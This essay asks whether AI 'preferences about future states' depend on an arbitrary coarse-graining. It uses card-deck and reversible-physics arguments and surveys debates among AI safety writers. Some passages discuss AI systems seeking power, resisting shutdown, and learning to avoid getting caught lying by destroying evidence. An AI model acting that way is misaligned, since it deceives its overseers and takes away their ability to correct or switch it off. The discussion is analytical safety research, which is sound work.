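# Whether preferences about future world states depend on an arbitrary choice of coarse-graining

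## Why preferences about the distant future are taken as a mark of dangerous AI

In the literature on risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a future-state preference ranks plans only by the state of the world well after they end. A preference for many paperclips to exist in 2050 is an example, while a preference for never telling a lie appears not to be. Writers on AI risk usually consider a system with the paperclip preference to be the dangerous kind, even though paperclips themselves are harmless.

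That verdict depends on what "the state of the world in 2050" includes. If it includes the position of every particle, it may well include traces of every lie anyone told in 2030, and then a preference for never lying could be described as a preference about 2050. If it includes only something coarser, such as the number of paperclips, then someone or something has to decide which exact arrangements of matter count as the same state. If that choice is arbitrary, the distinction between the two systems may be arbitrary too.

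### Instrumental convergence

The case against the paperclip system rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and continued operation. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known wording, from 2012 and quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), some means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A plan for paperclips in 2050 is more likely to succeed if the system has money, factories and electricity, and if nobody can switch it off in 2031. A plan for cancer cures would benefit from nearly the same things. Fraud along the way doesn't count against either plan, since only the outcome in 2050 matters to the system. The honest system has no obvious use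 for any of this, because it can satisfy its preference today by keeping quiet.

Thorstad thinks the thesis, as usually stated, conflates claims of very different strength. It is fairly easy to believe that power would help with many goals. It is harder to believe that many agents would therefore pursue power, because agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on a claim that is harder still to believe, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor the formal theorems are enough to establish this claim.

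In the bank example, Thorstad holds back partly because he cares how he gets the money, and an agent that cared only about 2050 would lack that restraint. But concern for other people's welfare could itself be a preference about the future, so a future-state preference makes an agent ruthless only if it leaves out the things people care about. Future-state preferences give an agent a reason to gather power, but how far it would go depends on what else it wants.

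### Future states and everything else

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) drew a distinction that later discussion keeps returning to, between preferences about future states and all other preferences. Someone who uses future-state preferences to choose between two courses of action compares how the world would be after each one is over, especially long after. With other preferences, the choice can depend on anything, including what happens during the course of action. Byrnes first called these "preferences over trajectories" but dropped the label when it confused readers. He calls future-state preferences "consequentialist", a narrower use of the word than in moral philosophy.

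Byrnes's own examples are close to the paperclip and honesty systems. "There will ultimately be lots of paperclips" amounts to a ranking of future states, but "the humans will remain in control" does not. An AI could satisfy "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" by disempowering everyone now and handing power back much later, which would not count as remaining in control. Byrnes drew the distinction because he doubted that any preference purely over future states could make an AI corrigible. A corrigible AI lets people shut it off or change its goals, repairs its off-switch if the switch breaks, and does not try to get the switch pressed. He sketched an AI that scores each plan twice, once for paperclips and once for whether humans stay in control.

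The distinction also changes what counts as a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argued in 2017 that an agent with consistent preferences over future states should act as if it maximized a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, because otherwise it wastes its own resources. His example, as Byrnes retells it, is a restaurant customer who will pay a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, a cent to swap pineapple for mushroom, and a cent to swap mushroom for pineapple again. After a hundred swaps, the customer has spent a dollar and holds a mushroom pizza that they could have kept after two swaps for two cents.

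Byrnes then supposes that the customer behaves the same way but has no interest in pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. This customer has spent a dollar on a hundred trips' worth of entertainment, which isn't self-defeating. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had made the general point in 2018 that any behaviour can be optimal for an agent whose preferences range over entire histories of the universe. So an onlooker cannot show that the customer is incoherent without first assuming what the customer's preferences are about.

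The restaurant example already depends on a choice of coarse-graining. To someone who cares about pizza, getting a mushroom pizza after two swaps or after a hundred is the same outcome, apart from a 98-cent difference, but to someone who cares about the waiter the outcomes are very different. If the description of the final state included a tally of the waiter's trips, it would reflect the entertainment too.

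### Why honesty may not stay outside the category

The honest system could still end up in this category. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), on artificial superintelligence, Byrnes describes consequentialism as having desires about what winds up happening and searching for actions that fulfil them. He argues that algorithms built for such a search, including reinforcement learning (training by reward), tend to turn a mild objective into a ruthless one. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Its makers could still call a system with the second objective honest, but it would have a preference about a later event, somebody finding out, which it could prevent by destroying evidence or getting rid of whoever might look.

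Byrnes contrasts this search with learning by imitation, which he thinks is the main source of current language models' abilities and relatively good behavior. The contrast is one of degree, and he grants in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the balance could shift as developers apply more reinforcement learning. If it does, he says, people should worry more about scheming.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers whether he wants honesty for its own sake. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, which sounds like fear of a future event. But he dreads exposure even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and open disagreement hardly troubles him even when it makes people think less of him. He concludes that his honesty comes mostly from pride in being honest. This is one person's introspection, so it is weak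 evidence about what a trained AI would have inside it. Still, it shows why the same truthful behaviour could come from a preference about the future or from a preference for being honest.

Byrnes's position through 2025 and 2026 is that an AI can have both kinds at once, and that the mixture can avoid instrumental convergence. He expects any superintelligence to have some future-state preferences, since wanting ambitious things to end up accomplished is the best way to accomplish them. He doubts that it must have nothing else. *Foom & Doom 2* goes through three reasons someone might expect the pure kind:

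- Pure agents might outcompete mixed ones. Byrnes replies that a single early superintelligence could shut out all rivals without being pure.
- Reflection within one mind might let the future-state preferences squash the others. He has seen no compelling version of this argument, though he is less sure of his ground.
- Training selects for high reward, and in the limit the highest scorer may be a system that pursues reward and nothing else. He finds this "real and scary" for the reward functions now standard in reinforcement learning, and hopes that a different sort of reward function would escape it.

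A commenter strengthened the argument from reflection. An AI with an aversion to committing murder itself need not build a successor with the same aversion, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive has strong reason to pass that goal on. Byrnes answered that some preferences fall between the two. An AI that wants the world to keep a certain property continuously, such as humans being in control, has reason to build successors that want the same, yet its preference is not only about the distant future. That seems right, but the answer doesn't cover a bare personal rule like "I never lie", which a successor still might not inherit. The *Notes* also leave open a related worry that an AI that wanted both some far-off end and to respect social norms might slowly change the norms until they permitted the end. Byrnes used to treat this failure as inevitable but now treats it as possible.

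### The dispute over "consequentialism"

*Foom & Doom 2* said Yudkowsky seems to expect superintelligence to be purely consequentialist, at least by default. Critics in the comments said this misrepresented him. They knew of no one who had argued that an AI could care only about the distant future, and they considered pure consequentialism at most a useful simplification for cases where value adds up over time, so that the future outweighs the present. Some also said Byrnes had mistaken what Yudkowsky's agents have preferences about. On their reading, a utility function ranks whole worlds, or whole trajectories of the universe, and a "consequence" is anything that depends on the agent's decision, whether or not it comes later. One of them suggested that Byrnes find another word for his own category.

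Byrnes replied that maximizing utility is an empty description without a restriction on what the utility function can depend on. He argued that Yudkowsky must be assuming some restriction if he can tell from watching the pizza customer that the customer is making a mistake. The critics agreed, and thought the example made it obvious that the customer cares about pizza. Byrnes added a note to the essay saying he may have misread Yudkowsky. He also clarified that caring about the world in both the year 3000 and the year 4000 still counts as a future-state preference, as long as what happens during the plan carries little weight.

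The critics have a decent case about what Yudkowsky meant. Byrnes had already added a correction to the 2021 essay after a reader pointed out that one well-known proposal for corrigibility used a utility function that was not over future states. But if the critics are right that all preferences are about whole trajectories, then the paperclip system and the honest system have the same type of preferences, and the danger has to come from which trajectories each one ranks highly. One commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* accepted this and called preferences over trajectories the purest form of consequentialism.

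Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now describe what it means for an AI to want something without mentioning time. The *Resources for Chapter 3* on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explain that an AI "wants" something if it will "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes", anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book on the blog Computational Complexity, focuses on whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

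Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and *The Road to Wanting*, from the same website, gives examples of them. A rock rolling downhill does not want anything, but an object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would begin to. A thermostat that holds a house between 70 and 74°F has a very simple version of wanting, without prediction or search. Some digger wasps repeat their burrow inspection forty times when an experimenter keeps moving their prey, but a wasp from another colony broke the pattern after two or three rounds, and beavers are probably more flexible still.

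The thermostat falls outside Byrnes's category because it keeps a temperature steady the whole time, with no distant date as its target. The phrase "certain sorts of outcomes" also assumes a way of grouping outcomes. "A house at 72°F", for example, covers an astronomical number of arrangements of air molecules. An observer can also pick the wrong sort of outcome. In an earlier post, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares imagines aliens watching early hominids and concluding that they act as though they want to maximize their genetic fitness. Then humans invent birth control. They had wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends all along, and in the ancestral environment, pursuing those had much the same result as pursuing genetic fitness.

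### States, descriptions and a deck of cards

A *microstate* is a complete physical description of a system at one moment, down to every particle. For a deck of cards, we can treat the exact order of the 52 cards as the microstate, which gives about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. A *macrostate* is a set of microstates that someone treats as the same for some purpose, such as all the orders with thirteen red cards in the top half. A *coarse-graining* is the rule that groups microstates into macrostates, here "count the reds in the top half and ignore everything else". The groups differ greatly in size. About 22 percent of all orders have exactly thirteen reds in the top half, while only one in roughly 500 trillion has all twenty-six.

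Now shuffle the deck by a fixed rule: cut it exactly in half and interleave the halves one card at a time, keeping the top card on top. The sequence of orders the deck passes through is its *trajectory*. This shuffle is an example of *reversible dynamics*, meaning that the exact present state fixes the past as well as the future. Two different orders never become the same order, and anyone who knows the present order can run the rule backwards. (Eight such shuffles bring a deck back to where it started.)

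If a deck has all its red cards on top, one shuffle makes it alternate red and black, and the count of reds drops from twenty-six to thirteen. Many decks that were never sorted by colour also have a count of thirteen, so someone who knows only the count cannot tell whether the deck was once sorted, although someone who knows the exact order and the number of shuffles can. A preference that the deck should never have been sorted therefore does not affect a ranking of final counts, though it could affect a ranking of final orders.

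### Three meanings of "observer-independent"

To ask whether a coarse-graining depends on the observer is to ask at least three things, and the answers can differ.

A grouping may *hold without minds*. The deck has some number of reds in its top half whether or not anyone counts them. This is a weak requirement, because every rule for grouping the deck's orders meets it, including rules based on the number of reds in even-numbered positions or the number of sevens next to queens. If objectivity required nothing more, a grouping by the number of paperclips in 2050 would be objective, and so would one designed to make the honest system count as a future-state maximizer.

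Observers may all agree on a grouping because they share a convention. Card players everywhere sort cards into four suits, but a physicist studying the deck as an object would not have to. Observers can also disagree when there is a plain fact to find, as when a player who cannot tell red from black loses track of the count. Even if human engineers agreed on what counts as a paperclip, an AI trained on different data, with different senses, might draw the boundary elsewhere.

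A grouping may also be *not arbitrary* in the sense that something favours it over its rivals. A blackjack player who counts cards groups tens with face cards because they have the same value in the game. This grouping depends on minds, since people invented blackjack, but a player who grouped the cards by suit instead would do worse. This sense matters most for sorting AI systems. Suppose one auditor describes 2050 by its stock of paperclips and another by a complete record of everything anyone has ever said. Only the second auditor can write the honest system's preference as a ranking of states in 2050. Both descriptions could be accurate, and each auditor could understand the other's. Unless something about the world or the AI favours one description, the auditors have no way to settle whether the honest system belongs in the dangerous category.

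## How any preference can be rewritten as a preference about final microstates

If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact microstate of the world in 2050 determines everything that happened before it, including everything anyone has ever said. Any preference about what happens along the way can therefore be restated as a preference about the final microstate, even though a complete record of past speech can seem a contrived way to describe the world in 2050.

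### From trajectories to final states

Take a closed system, meaning one that nothing outside it can affect, and fix a final date. The argument has four steps.

1. The starting microstate x and the laws fix the whole trajectory, h(x), and with it the final microstate, F(x).
2. Because the laws are reversible, two different starting microstates never lead to the same final one. Each final microstate y that can occur therefore has exactly one starting point, F⁻¹(y), and exactly one trajectory leading to it.
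3. Suppose an agent scores trajectories by some rule U. Give each final microstate the score of the trajectory that led to it: V(y) = U(h(F⁻¹(y))).
4. V ranks final microstates exactly as U ranks trajectories, and V depends on nothing except the microstate on the final date.

For the honest system, V is 1 for every microstate of 2050 with no lie in its past and 0 for all the others. A system that tried to make V equal 1 would choose the same actions as a system that tried never to lie. This holds even if the system is unsure what its actions will lead to, because "V equals 1" and "no lies" have the same probability under every plan. The same four steps work for other preferences, such as that of the restaurant customer who enjoys making the waiter run.

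The closed system has to include the agent. Suppose a robot pushes a box a metre to the left and then a metre to the right, or does so in the opposite order. The box ends up in the same place either way, but the robot's memory and motors end up in slightly different states. Although each push is reversible, the two histories merge in a description that leaves out the robot. The system also has to be very large. By 2050, some of the light that bounced off a liar's face in 2030 will be twenty light years away, so the exact state of the Earth alone might not determine whether anyone lied. A slightly rounded description might not determine it either, because small errors in the velocities of air molecules grow with every collision.

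The laws need to fix the past, but they don't strictly need to fix the future. A random coin toss does no harm if its result leaves a trace, because each ending still has only one past. Standard quantum mechanics without collapse satisfies the requirement, since the quantum state of a closed system changes in a reversible way that physicists call unitary. (The final quantum state might then contain branches in which the agent lied and branches in which it did not, so "never lie" would first need a version that covers branches.)

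Collapse theories do not satisfy this condition, because the quantum state sometimes jumps at random and two different states can jump to the same one. If one electron's spin points up and another's points sideways, a vertical measurement can leave both pointing up, and you can't then tell from the spins which was which. The argument is therefore not guaranteed to work in such a world, though it would still work for any event that left a trace somewhere else, such as in the experimenter's notes.

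### Three chances to lie

The preferences can be counted in a small example where an agent answers three questions, each time either telling the truth (T) or lying (L). Each answer leaves a card on a table, face up for a truth and face down for a lie, and nobody touches the cards afterwards. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, and each produces a different final arrangement of the cards.

There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort the histories into good and bad, including the two trivial ones where every history is good or every history is bad. Each of these is also a way of sorting the final arrangements. Someone who describes the table exactly must therefore accept all 256 as preferences about the final state, including "never lie", "lie only on the second question" and anything else that depends on the answers.

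Suppose instead that two auditors, Ana and Ben, inspect the table and keep shorter records. Ana writes down how many cards are face down. Ben writes down whether the first card is face down and whether the number of face-down cards is even or odd.

| History | Ana's record | Ben's record |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 lies | first true, even |
| TTL | 1 lie | first true, odd |
| TLT | 1 lie | first true, odd |
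| LTT | 1 lie | first a lie, odd |
| TLL | 2 lies | first true, even |
| LTL | 2 lies | first a lie, even |
| LLT | 2 lies | first a lie, even |
| LLL | 3 lies | first a lie, odd |

Ana can express a sorting only if it gives histories with the same record the same label. She has four possible records, so she can express 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 sortings. Ben also has four possible records, so he can express 16 too, but they are mostly different ones. Under "never lie", only TTT is good. Ana can express that as "zero lies", but Ben cannot, because TTT and TLL look the same in his records. Ben can express "do not lie the first time" by reading the first card, but Ana cannot, because she cannot tell TTL from LTT.

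Only four of the 256 sortings are available to both auditors. Two are trivial, and the other two are "lie an even number of times" and "lie an odd number of times", which hardly anyone would care about. Another 228 are available to neither auditor.

Ana would therefore say that an agent committed to never lying has a preference about the final state, and that an agent committed only to a truthful first answer does not. Ben would say the reverse. Both of their records of the table are accurate, and neither is more detailed than the other. If they pooled their records, they could distinguish six cases and express 2⁶ = 64 sortings, including both of the disputed ones. They still could not express "do not lie the second time", because neither of them recorded the difference between TTL and TLT. Recording more detail would make more preferences count, until all 256 did.

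The numbers grow quickly. With twenty questions, there are about a million histories, and the number of ways to sort them has about 315,000 digits. Ana could express about two million of those ways.

### A theorem that needs histories to merge

If an exact description turns every preference into a preference about final states, then a substantive result about such preferences must rely on a coarser description. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) is an example. It uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state or its probabilities. In their version nothing is random, and the agent values only the state at a final time T. The paper shows that some policies, or rules for choosing an action in each state at each time, cannot be optimal unless the agent values all final states equally.

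The main example is a policy of always staying put. Suppose an agent can get from any room in a house to any other in one step. If the policy is optimal, staying in the kitchen must be at least as good as ending up in the bedroom, and staying in the bedroom must be at least as good as ending up in the kitchen. The two rooms must therefore be equally good places to end up. The same reasoning applies to every pair of rooms, so the policy can be optimal only if the agent doesn't care where it ends up.

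The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it:

V[S, t] = max V[S′, t+1], over all states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a next state with the highest value. Suppose that at some moment the agent could move to either A or B from two different states, and the policy picks A from one and B from the other. Both choices can be optimal only if A and B have equal value, which means the final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must also have equal value. These equalities are transitive, so if they connect all the final states, only the trivial values remain. If they leave two or more separate groups of final states, one can order the groups consistently with all of the policy's choices and number them in that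 order, which gives non-trivial values that make the policy optimal.

This partly answers the complaint, familiar from Shah's result, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. If the agent can receive rewards at every step, any policy is optimal for rewards that favour whatever it does. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to an electric field. Every field could come from some arrangement of charges, so nobody can rule out a field without knowing where the charges are. But in a region with no charges, far fewer fields are possible. Similarly, their theorem restricts an agent's behaviour while it isn't yet getting what it cares about.

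The proof requires two states with the same two options. If the agent always starts in the same state and the graph of states is a tree, so that branches never rejoin, then no two states share a next state. No inconsistency can arise, and any path is the best way to reach its end state. Byrnes pointed this out in the comments, and Wentworth replied that it was "technically correct".

Another commenter reached the same conclusion using a building with two prize rooms and two entrances. If only the room matters, an agent that goes to Prize Room A from the front door but to Prize Room B from the side door is inconsistent. The commenter then redrew the diagram so that each state included the agent's route, and gave three points to every history in which the agent had gone straight ahead. "Room A from the front door" and "Room A from the side door" were now different states, and the same behaviour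 was optimal. The commenter concluded that paths never merge if states contain their own history. The reply was "That all looks correct."

The agent in the house can escape the theorem's conclusion in the same way. If the final state includes where the agent has been, the agent can value the endings in which it never moved. Under reversible laws, exact microstates always contain this information. The theorem therefore constrains real agents only under a description coarse enough that different histories can lead to the same final state, and neither the theorem nor its proof supplies such a description.

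### Is the rewriting only a technicality?

The commenter keith_wynroe had raised the general objection in the same thread. If someone cares which path leads to an outcome, the path will show up as some difference in the final state, so calling something a "preference over future states" may not rule out much. The commenter suggested that people who think it does are tacitly grouping exact states by the properties that interest them.

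Byrnes agreed that, as a matter of physics, a preference for never using one's pinky finger is equivalent to some condition on the world on 1 January 2050. That condition might give the speed of a particular air molecule to many decimal places, then the speed of another, and so on for a googolplex more lines. But he considered this "kind of an irrelevant technicality" because, as far as anyone can measure, many different routes in the real world lead to the same endpoint. Someone who cares what a history ledger will say in 2050 could do whatever they liked for 25 years and then alter the ledger.

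Wentworth gave a different reason for setting microstates aside. An agent in an MDP observes the entire state at every step, and no real agent can observe a whole microstate. A proper treatment would need to model the agent's uncertainty about the current state, and Wentworth and Lorell say that such uncertainty "completely destroys the proof". This is a good reason not to apply the theorem to microstates, but not a reason to choose one coarser description over another. Many real agents can't observe everything that matters at the level of rooms and ledgers either.

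Someone else in the thread wrote that "the territory has no cycles but any map of it does", meaning that histories merge in our descriptions and never in the world itself. Another commenter disagreed because two programs with very different running times can compute the same function. The reply was that a function is an abstraction and so belongs to the map. Given reversible laws, the reply seems right. A slow program and a fast one may both print "4", but the slow one has probably used more electricity and warmed the room a little more. A description that merges the two endings omits these differences but is still true, since both programs did print "4". Calling that description a map therefore doesn't show that the choice of map is arbitrary.

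#### The length of the rewritten preference

Byrnes's googolplex of lines might suggest that the rewritten preference is too long for anyone to have. The commenter dxu made a similar argument in reply to keith_wynroe. The length of a description depends on the programming language, but any general-purpose language can simulate any other using a translator of fixed length. By dxu's estimate, writing a rule of conduct as a goal about whole histories of the universe would take roughly 2^(10^80) bits. A language in which that goal was short would need a translator about as long as the goal itself, which no physical system could store.

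keith_wynroe replied that two languages can disagree greatly about which goals are simple even when the translator between them is fairly short. The same difficulty is well known in the theory of prediction, where *Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* discusses a method that gives simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. Which hypotheses count as simpler, and so what the method predicts, depends on which universal computer measures their length. keith_wynroe also doubted the size of dxu's number.

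That doubt was justified, because the formula in step 3 describes the rewritten preference using only the original rule, the laws of physics and an instruction to run those laws backwards. If "never lie" has a description of manageable length, so does its rewritten version.

The deck of cards shows where the enormous numbers come from. Suppose someone prefers that all the red cards were on top of the deck three shuffles ago. About 1.6 × 10⁵³ present orders (26! × 26!) satisfy this preference, and listing them would take more paper than the Earth could supply. But the rule "undo three shuffles and check whether the top 26 cards are red" fits on one line. Byrnes's condition on air molecules is similar. Checking it would take an extraordinary amount of computation, but a short program could specify it.

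#### The knowledge it requires

A stronger objection is that no agent could use the rewritten preference. To evaluate it in 2050, someone would have to measure every particle within twenty light years. To plan with it in 2030, an agent would have to predict all those measurements. People decide not to lie without doing either.

But an agent can satisfy the rewritten preference without knowing anything about molecules, just by not lying. The original and rewritten preferences recommend the same act in every situation, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. If the honest agent doesn't "really" have the rewritten preference, the reason must lie in how it chooses, such as what it can measure or what it represents. It is sensible to consider these factors, but they make the category depend on the agent's abilities or inner workings as well as on what the preference ranks. They also don't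 help Ana and Ben, since anyone who can see three cards can keep either record.

Byrnes's claim is easier to defend if "irrelevant" means irrelevant to danger. A system that wants paperclips in 2050 has reason to seek money and factories because many routes lead to a world with lots of paperclips, and power makes more of them available. An exact microstate has only one route leading to it. If the system prefers microstates with no lie in their past, no amount of money would let it lie and still reach one of them. Rewriting honesty as a preference about the final state therefore gives the honest system no new reason to gather power. So having a preference about the final state, taken literally, can't be what makes a system dangerous.

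### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers of mind have argued over a similar construction since 1988, when Hilary Putnam published a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. If Putnam was right, and running the right program is enough to have a mind, then a rock has a mind. Putnam had helped found the view that minds are programs, but he concluded that it could not be the basis of a theory of mind. David Chalmers sets out and criticizes the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

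In the proof, Putnam compares a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation from the surroundings keeps changing the rock slightly, so its exact state never repeats. Putnam calls the rock's exact states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and those during the other three "B". Under this labelling the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does. A different labelling would match the rock to a different machine.

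Both Putnam's proof and the rewriting of preferences require that exact states never coincide and that we can label them however we like. Chalmers declines to rely on the objection that Putnam's "A" is an unnatural jumble of unrelated states. If having a mind is an objective matter, the distinction between natural and unnatural states would have to be objective too, and he doubts that there is an objective distinction that would support the objection. Someone who dismisses a strange grouping of states of the world in 2050 as unnatural would also have to show that such a distinction exists.

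Chalmers objects that implementing a machine depends on what would happen as well as what does happen. A real implementation has to go from A to B however it got into A. If a cloud had passed over Putnam's rock at 12:03, the rock's exact states would have been different, and the labels might not have applied to them. The machine may also have states that don't come up during those seven minutes, and the labelling doesn't specify what the rock would do in them.

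Rewriting preferences does not have this weakness. Putnam builds his labels from a single run, whereas V scores the final microstate of every trajectory the physical laws allow, including those on which the agent behaves differently or a cloud passes over. The laws guarantee that if U ranks one trajectory above another, V ranks their final microstates the same way.

Chalmers then shows that Putnam's construction is easy to repair. Any object with a clock (a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position someone sets it to) implements every automaton that takes no input, even with the "what would happen" conditions in force. He avoids this result by considering machines with more structure, which *Causal Topology* (2019), a blog post about his theory, describes as automata whose inputs, outputs and states have several components. In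 Chalmers's account, each component has to correspond to a part of the physical system, and the parts have to affect one another as the components do.

A comparable requirement for preferences would be that the features making an ending good are found in identifiable parts of the world. The three cards would meet this requirement, but a pattern spread over every air molecule would not. Ana's and Ben's records would both meet it too.

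The dispute over rocks continues. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejected Chalmers's appeal to counterfactuals. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes up Bishop's version of the argument, in which computationalism implies that minds are everywhere.

Scott Aaronson's reply, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), uses the example of a waterfall. If physics is reversible, the waterfall carries each of n initial states to a different final state. Suppose we want it to perform some rearrangement σ of the numbers from 1 to n, which might encode good replies to chess positions. We can label the i-th initial state "i" and the final state it leads to "σ(i)". Under these labels, the waterfall performs σ and so plays chess if σ encodes those replies.

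Aaronson responds by considering how someone would use the waterfall to play chess. The player would have to translate a chess position into an initial state of the waterfall, and then translate the final state back into a move. He argues that any procedure for doing this would almost certainly solve the chess problem by itself and make no real use of the waterfall. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one, about as fast, that does not. He concludes more generally that a claim that two computations are equivalent has content only if one can translate between them with resources too weak to solve either problem alone.

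This suggests a test. A preference would count as being about the final state only if someone could tell from that state how well it was satisfied, with little work and in particular without reconstructing the past. A preference about the number of paperclips in 2050 would pass, and "never lie" would fail if the only traces of lying were in the motion of air molecules. Unlike the waterfall, the molecules do contain the answer, but extracting it would require recomputing twenty years of history.

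Whether a lie can be read out of the molecules with "little work" depends on what that phrase means. Computer scientists usually call a task easy if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. By that standard, reading out the lie might be easy, at least on a quantum computer, because running reversible laws backwards takes about as many steps as running them forwards. Aaronson mentions a stricter standard, which allows a machine only enough working memory to keep track of a few positions and totals. Such a machine could count the paperclips in a long inventory, but it almost certainly could not run complicated laws backwards.

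On the stricter standard, the test excludes the preference about air molecules for a reason unrelated to anyone's interests. But it makes the classification depend on the physical traces that events leave. "Never lie" passes if every lie leaves a card on a table and fails if it leaves only warm air, although the agent wants the same thing in both cases. The test also doesn't settle the disagreement between Ana and Ben, because it takes almost no work to count the face-down cards, or to look at the first card and check whether the total is even.

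## The view that the choice of outcomes is a modelling convention

Ana and Ben disagreed about honest agents because they kept different records of the same table, and perhaps the disagreement was not a real one. The theory of choice begins with a set of *outcomes*, the things an agent's preferences rank, and whoever applies the theory decides what goes into the set. On this view, saying that an AI "has preferences about future states" describes the model that someone chose for it. Another modeller could describe the same AI differently, and neither would be mistaken.

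The theorem behind most talk of utility functions supports this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s, considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which gives every outcome some probability. They made four assumptions about the agent:

- It can compare any two lotteries, even if only to be indifferent between them (completeness).
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity).
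- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which it prefers (independence).

Such an agent acts as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the lottery with the highest average utility. We can find these numbers by giving the best outcome, A, a utility of 1 and the worst outcome, C, a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7. All of this holds whatever A, B and C are, whether pizzas, states of the world in 2050 or complete histories of the universe.

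The statistician Leonard Savage, who built another standard version of the theory, required that a description "leave no relevant aspect undescribed". Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, points out that the theory provides no way to check this. A textbook bet on the colour of a ball that lists only sums of money as outcomes assumes that you don't care about the colour for its own sake. If you do, the list is wrong, but you can't discover this from the axioms. Mamou would leave the choice of list to a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet worked out.

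### Any behaviour maximizes something

If outcomes are histories, the theorem is compatible with any behaviour. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a short proof. Suppose we know an agent's policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history h. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step, and any agent that ever acts differently scores less, so the agent maximizes U.

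Suppose a robot twitches left or right ten times, in a fixed pattern R that somebody generated at random. A utility function U gives each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns one point for every twitch that matches R, so R gets ten points and its exact opposite gets none. The robot maximizes U, though hardly anyone would say that it wants anything. Shah's examples include a twitching robot and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Nobody can exploit either, because neither has anything it is trying to keep.

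Most of the theorem's axioms are about lotteries, and someone who only watches one history unfold learns nothing about how the agent ranks lotteries. That leaves only transitivity, which is easy to satisfy by putting the actual history at the top of the ranking. When a reader objected that engineers can also test what a system would do in situations that never arise, Shah agreed that the theorem then rules something out. He did not conclude that the theorem is useless, but he still denied that coherence arguments alone, without assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely, show that AI is dangerous.

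He argued against inferring goals from intelligence. An AI could predict the world very well without any of its predictions affecting its twitches. He noted that the usual argument for instrumental convergence assumes an AI that already has goals, so it can't prove that an intelligent AI must have them.

A natural fix is to require that outcomes be states of the world at a single time. Shah replied that the theorem applies equally well to states and to histories, so this requirement is an extra assumption. He also doubted that it would be enough unless the states were very coarse and included only features humans care about. For example, a state that includes the wear on each of the robot's joints might reveal which pattern the robot followed, and the robot could then count as wanting that pattern of wear.

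### States or trajectories

In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared two kinds of outcome, states and trajectories. He treated the world as a Markov decision process in which each state is a snapshot of the entire universe. Preferences over states rank these snapshots without regard to what came before. Preferences over trajectories rank complete sequences of states and actions, only one of which ever happens.

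Ngo's main example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go from there to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences are about which city to be in, those preferences are circular and have cost the traveller $150. If they are about trajectories, the traveller may like making the round trip. Yudkowsky had used a similar trip to illustrate incoherence, so Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky didn't mean preferences over trajectories.

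But preferences over states leave out some ordinary goals. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. You couldn't tell from any single state whether you had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. (Reversible physics would preserve the answer in the exact microstate, but Ngo set this aside, partly because preferences over states would then have all the problems of preferences over trajectories.) Shah gave him another example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

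Preferences over trajectories allow all of these goals, but Shah proved that they also allow everything else. Ngo considered this a decisive objection to using them in claims that advanced AI will appear coherent.

Preferences over states have much the same defect. The traveller never returns to exactly the same state, since they are now older and remember the trip. Similarly, someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later need not be inconsistent, because the second offer leads to a state that includes a memory of having refused. Most people would call this inconsistent because they ignore such differences, but no axiom requires an AI to ignore them. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can also do anything without being incoherent, and so can an agent with sufficiently strange beliefs. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence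 to predict behaviour and to talk instead about "goal-directedness", Shah's informal and openly subjective notion.

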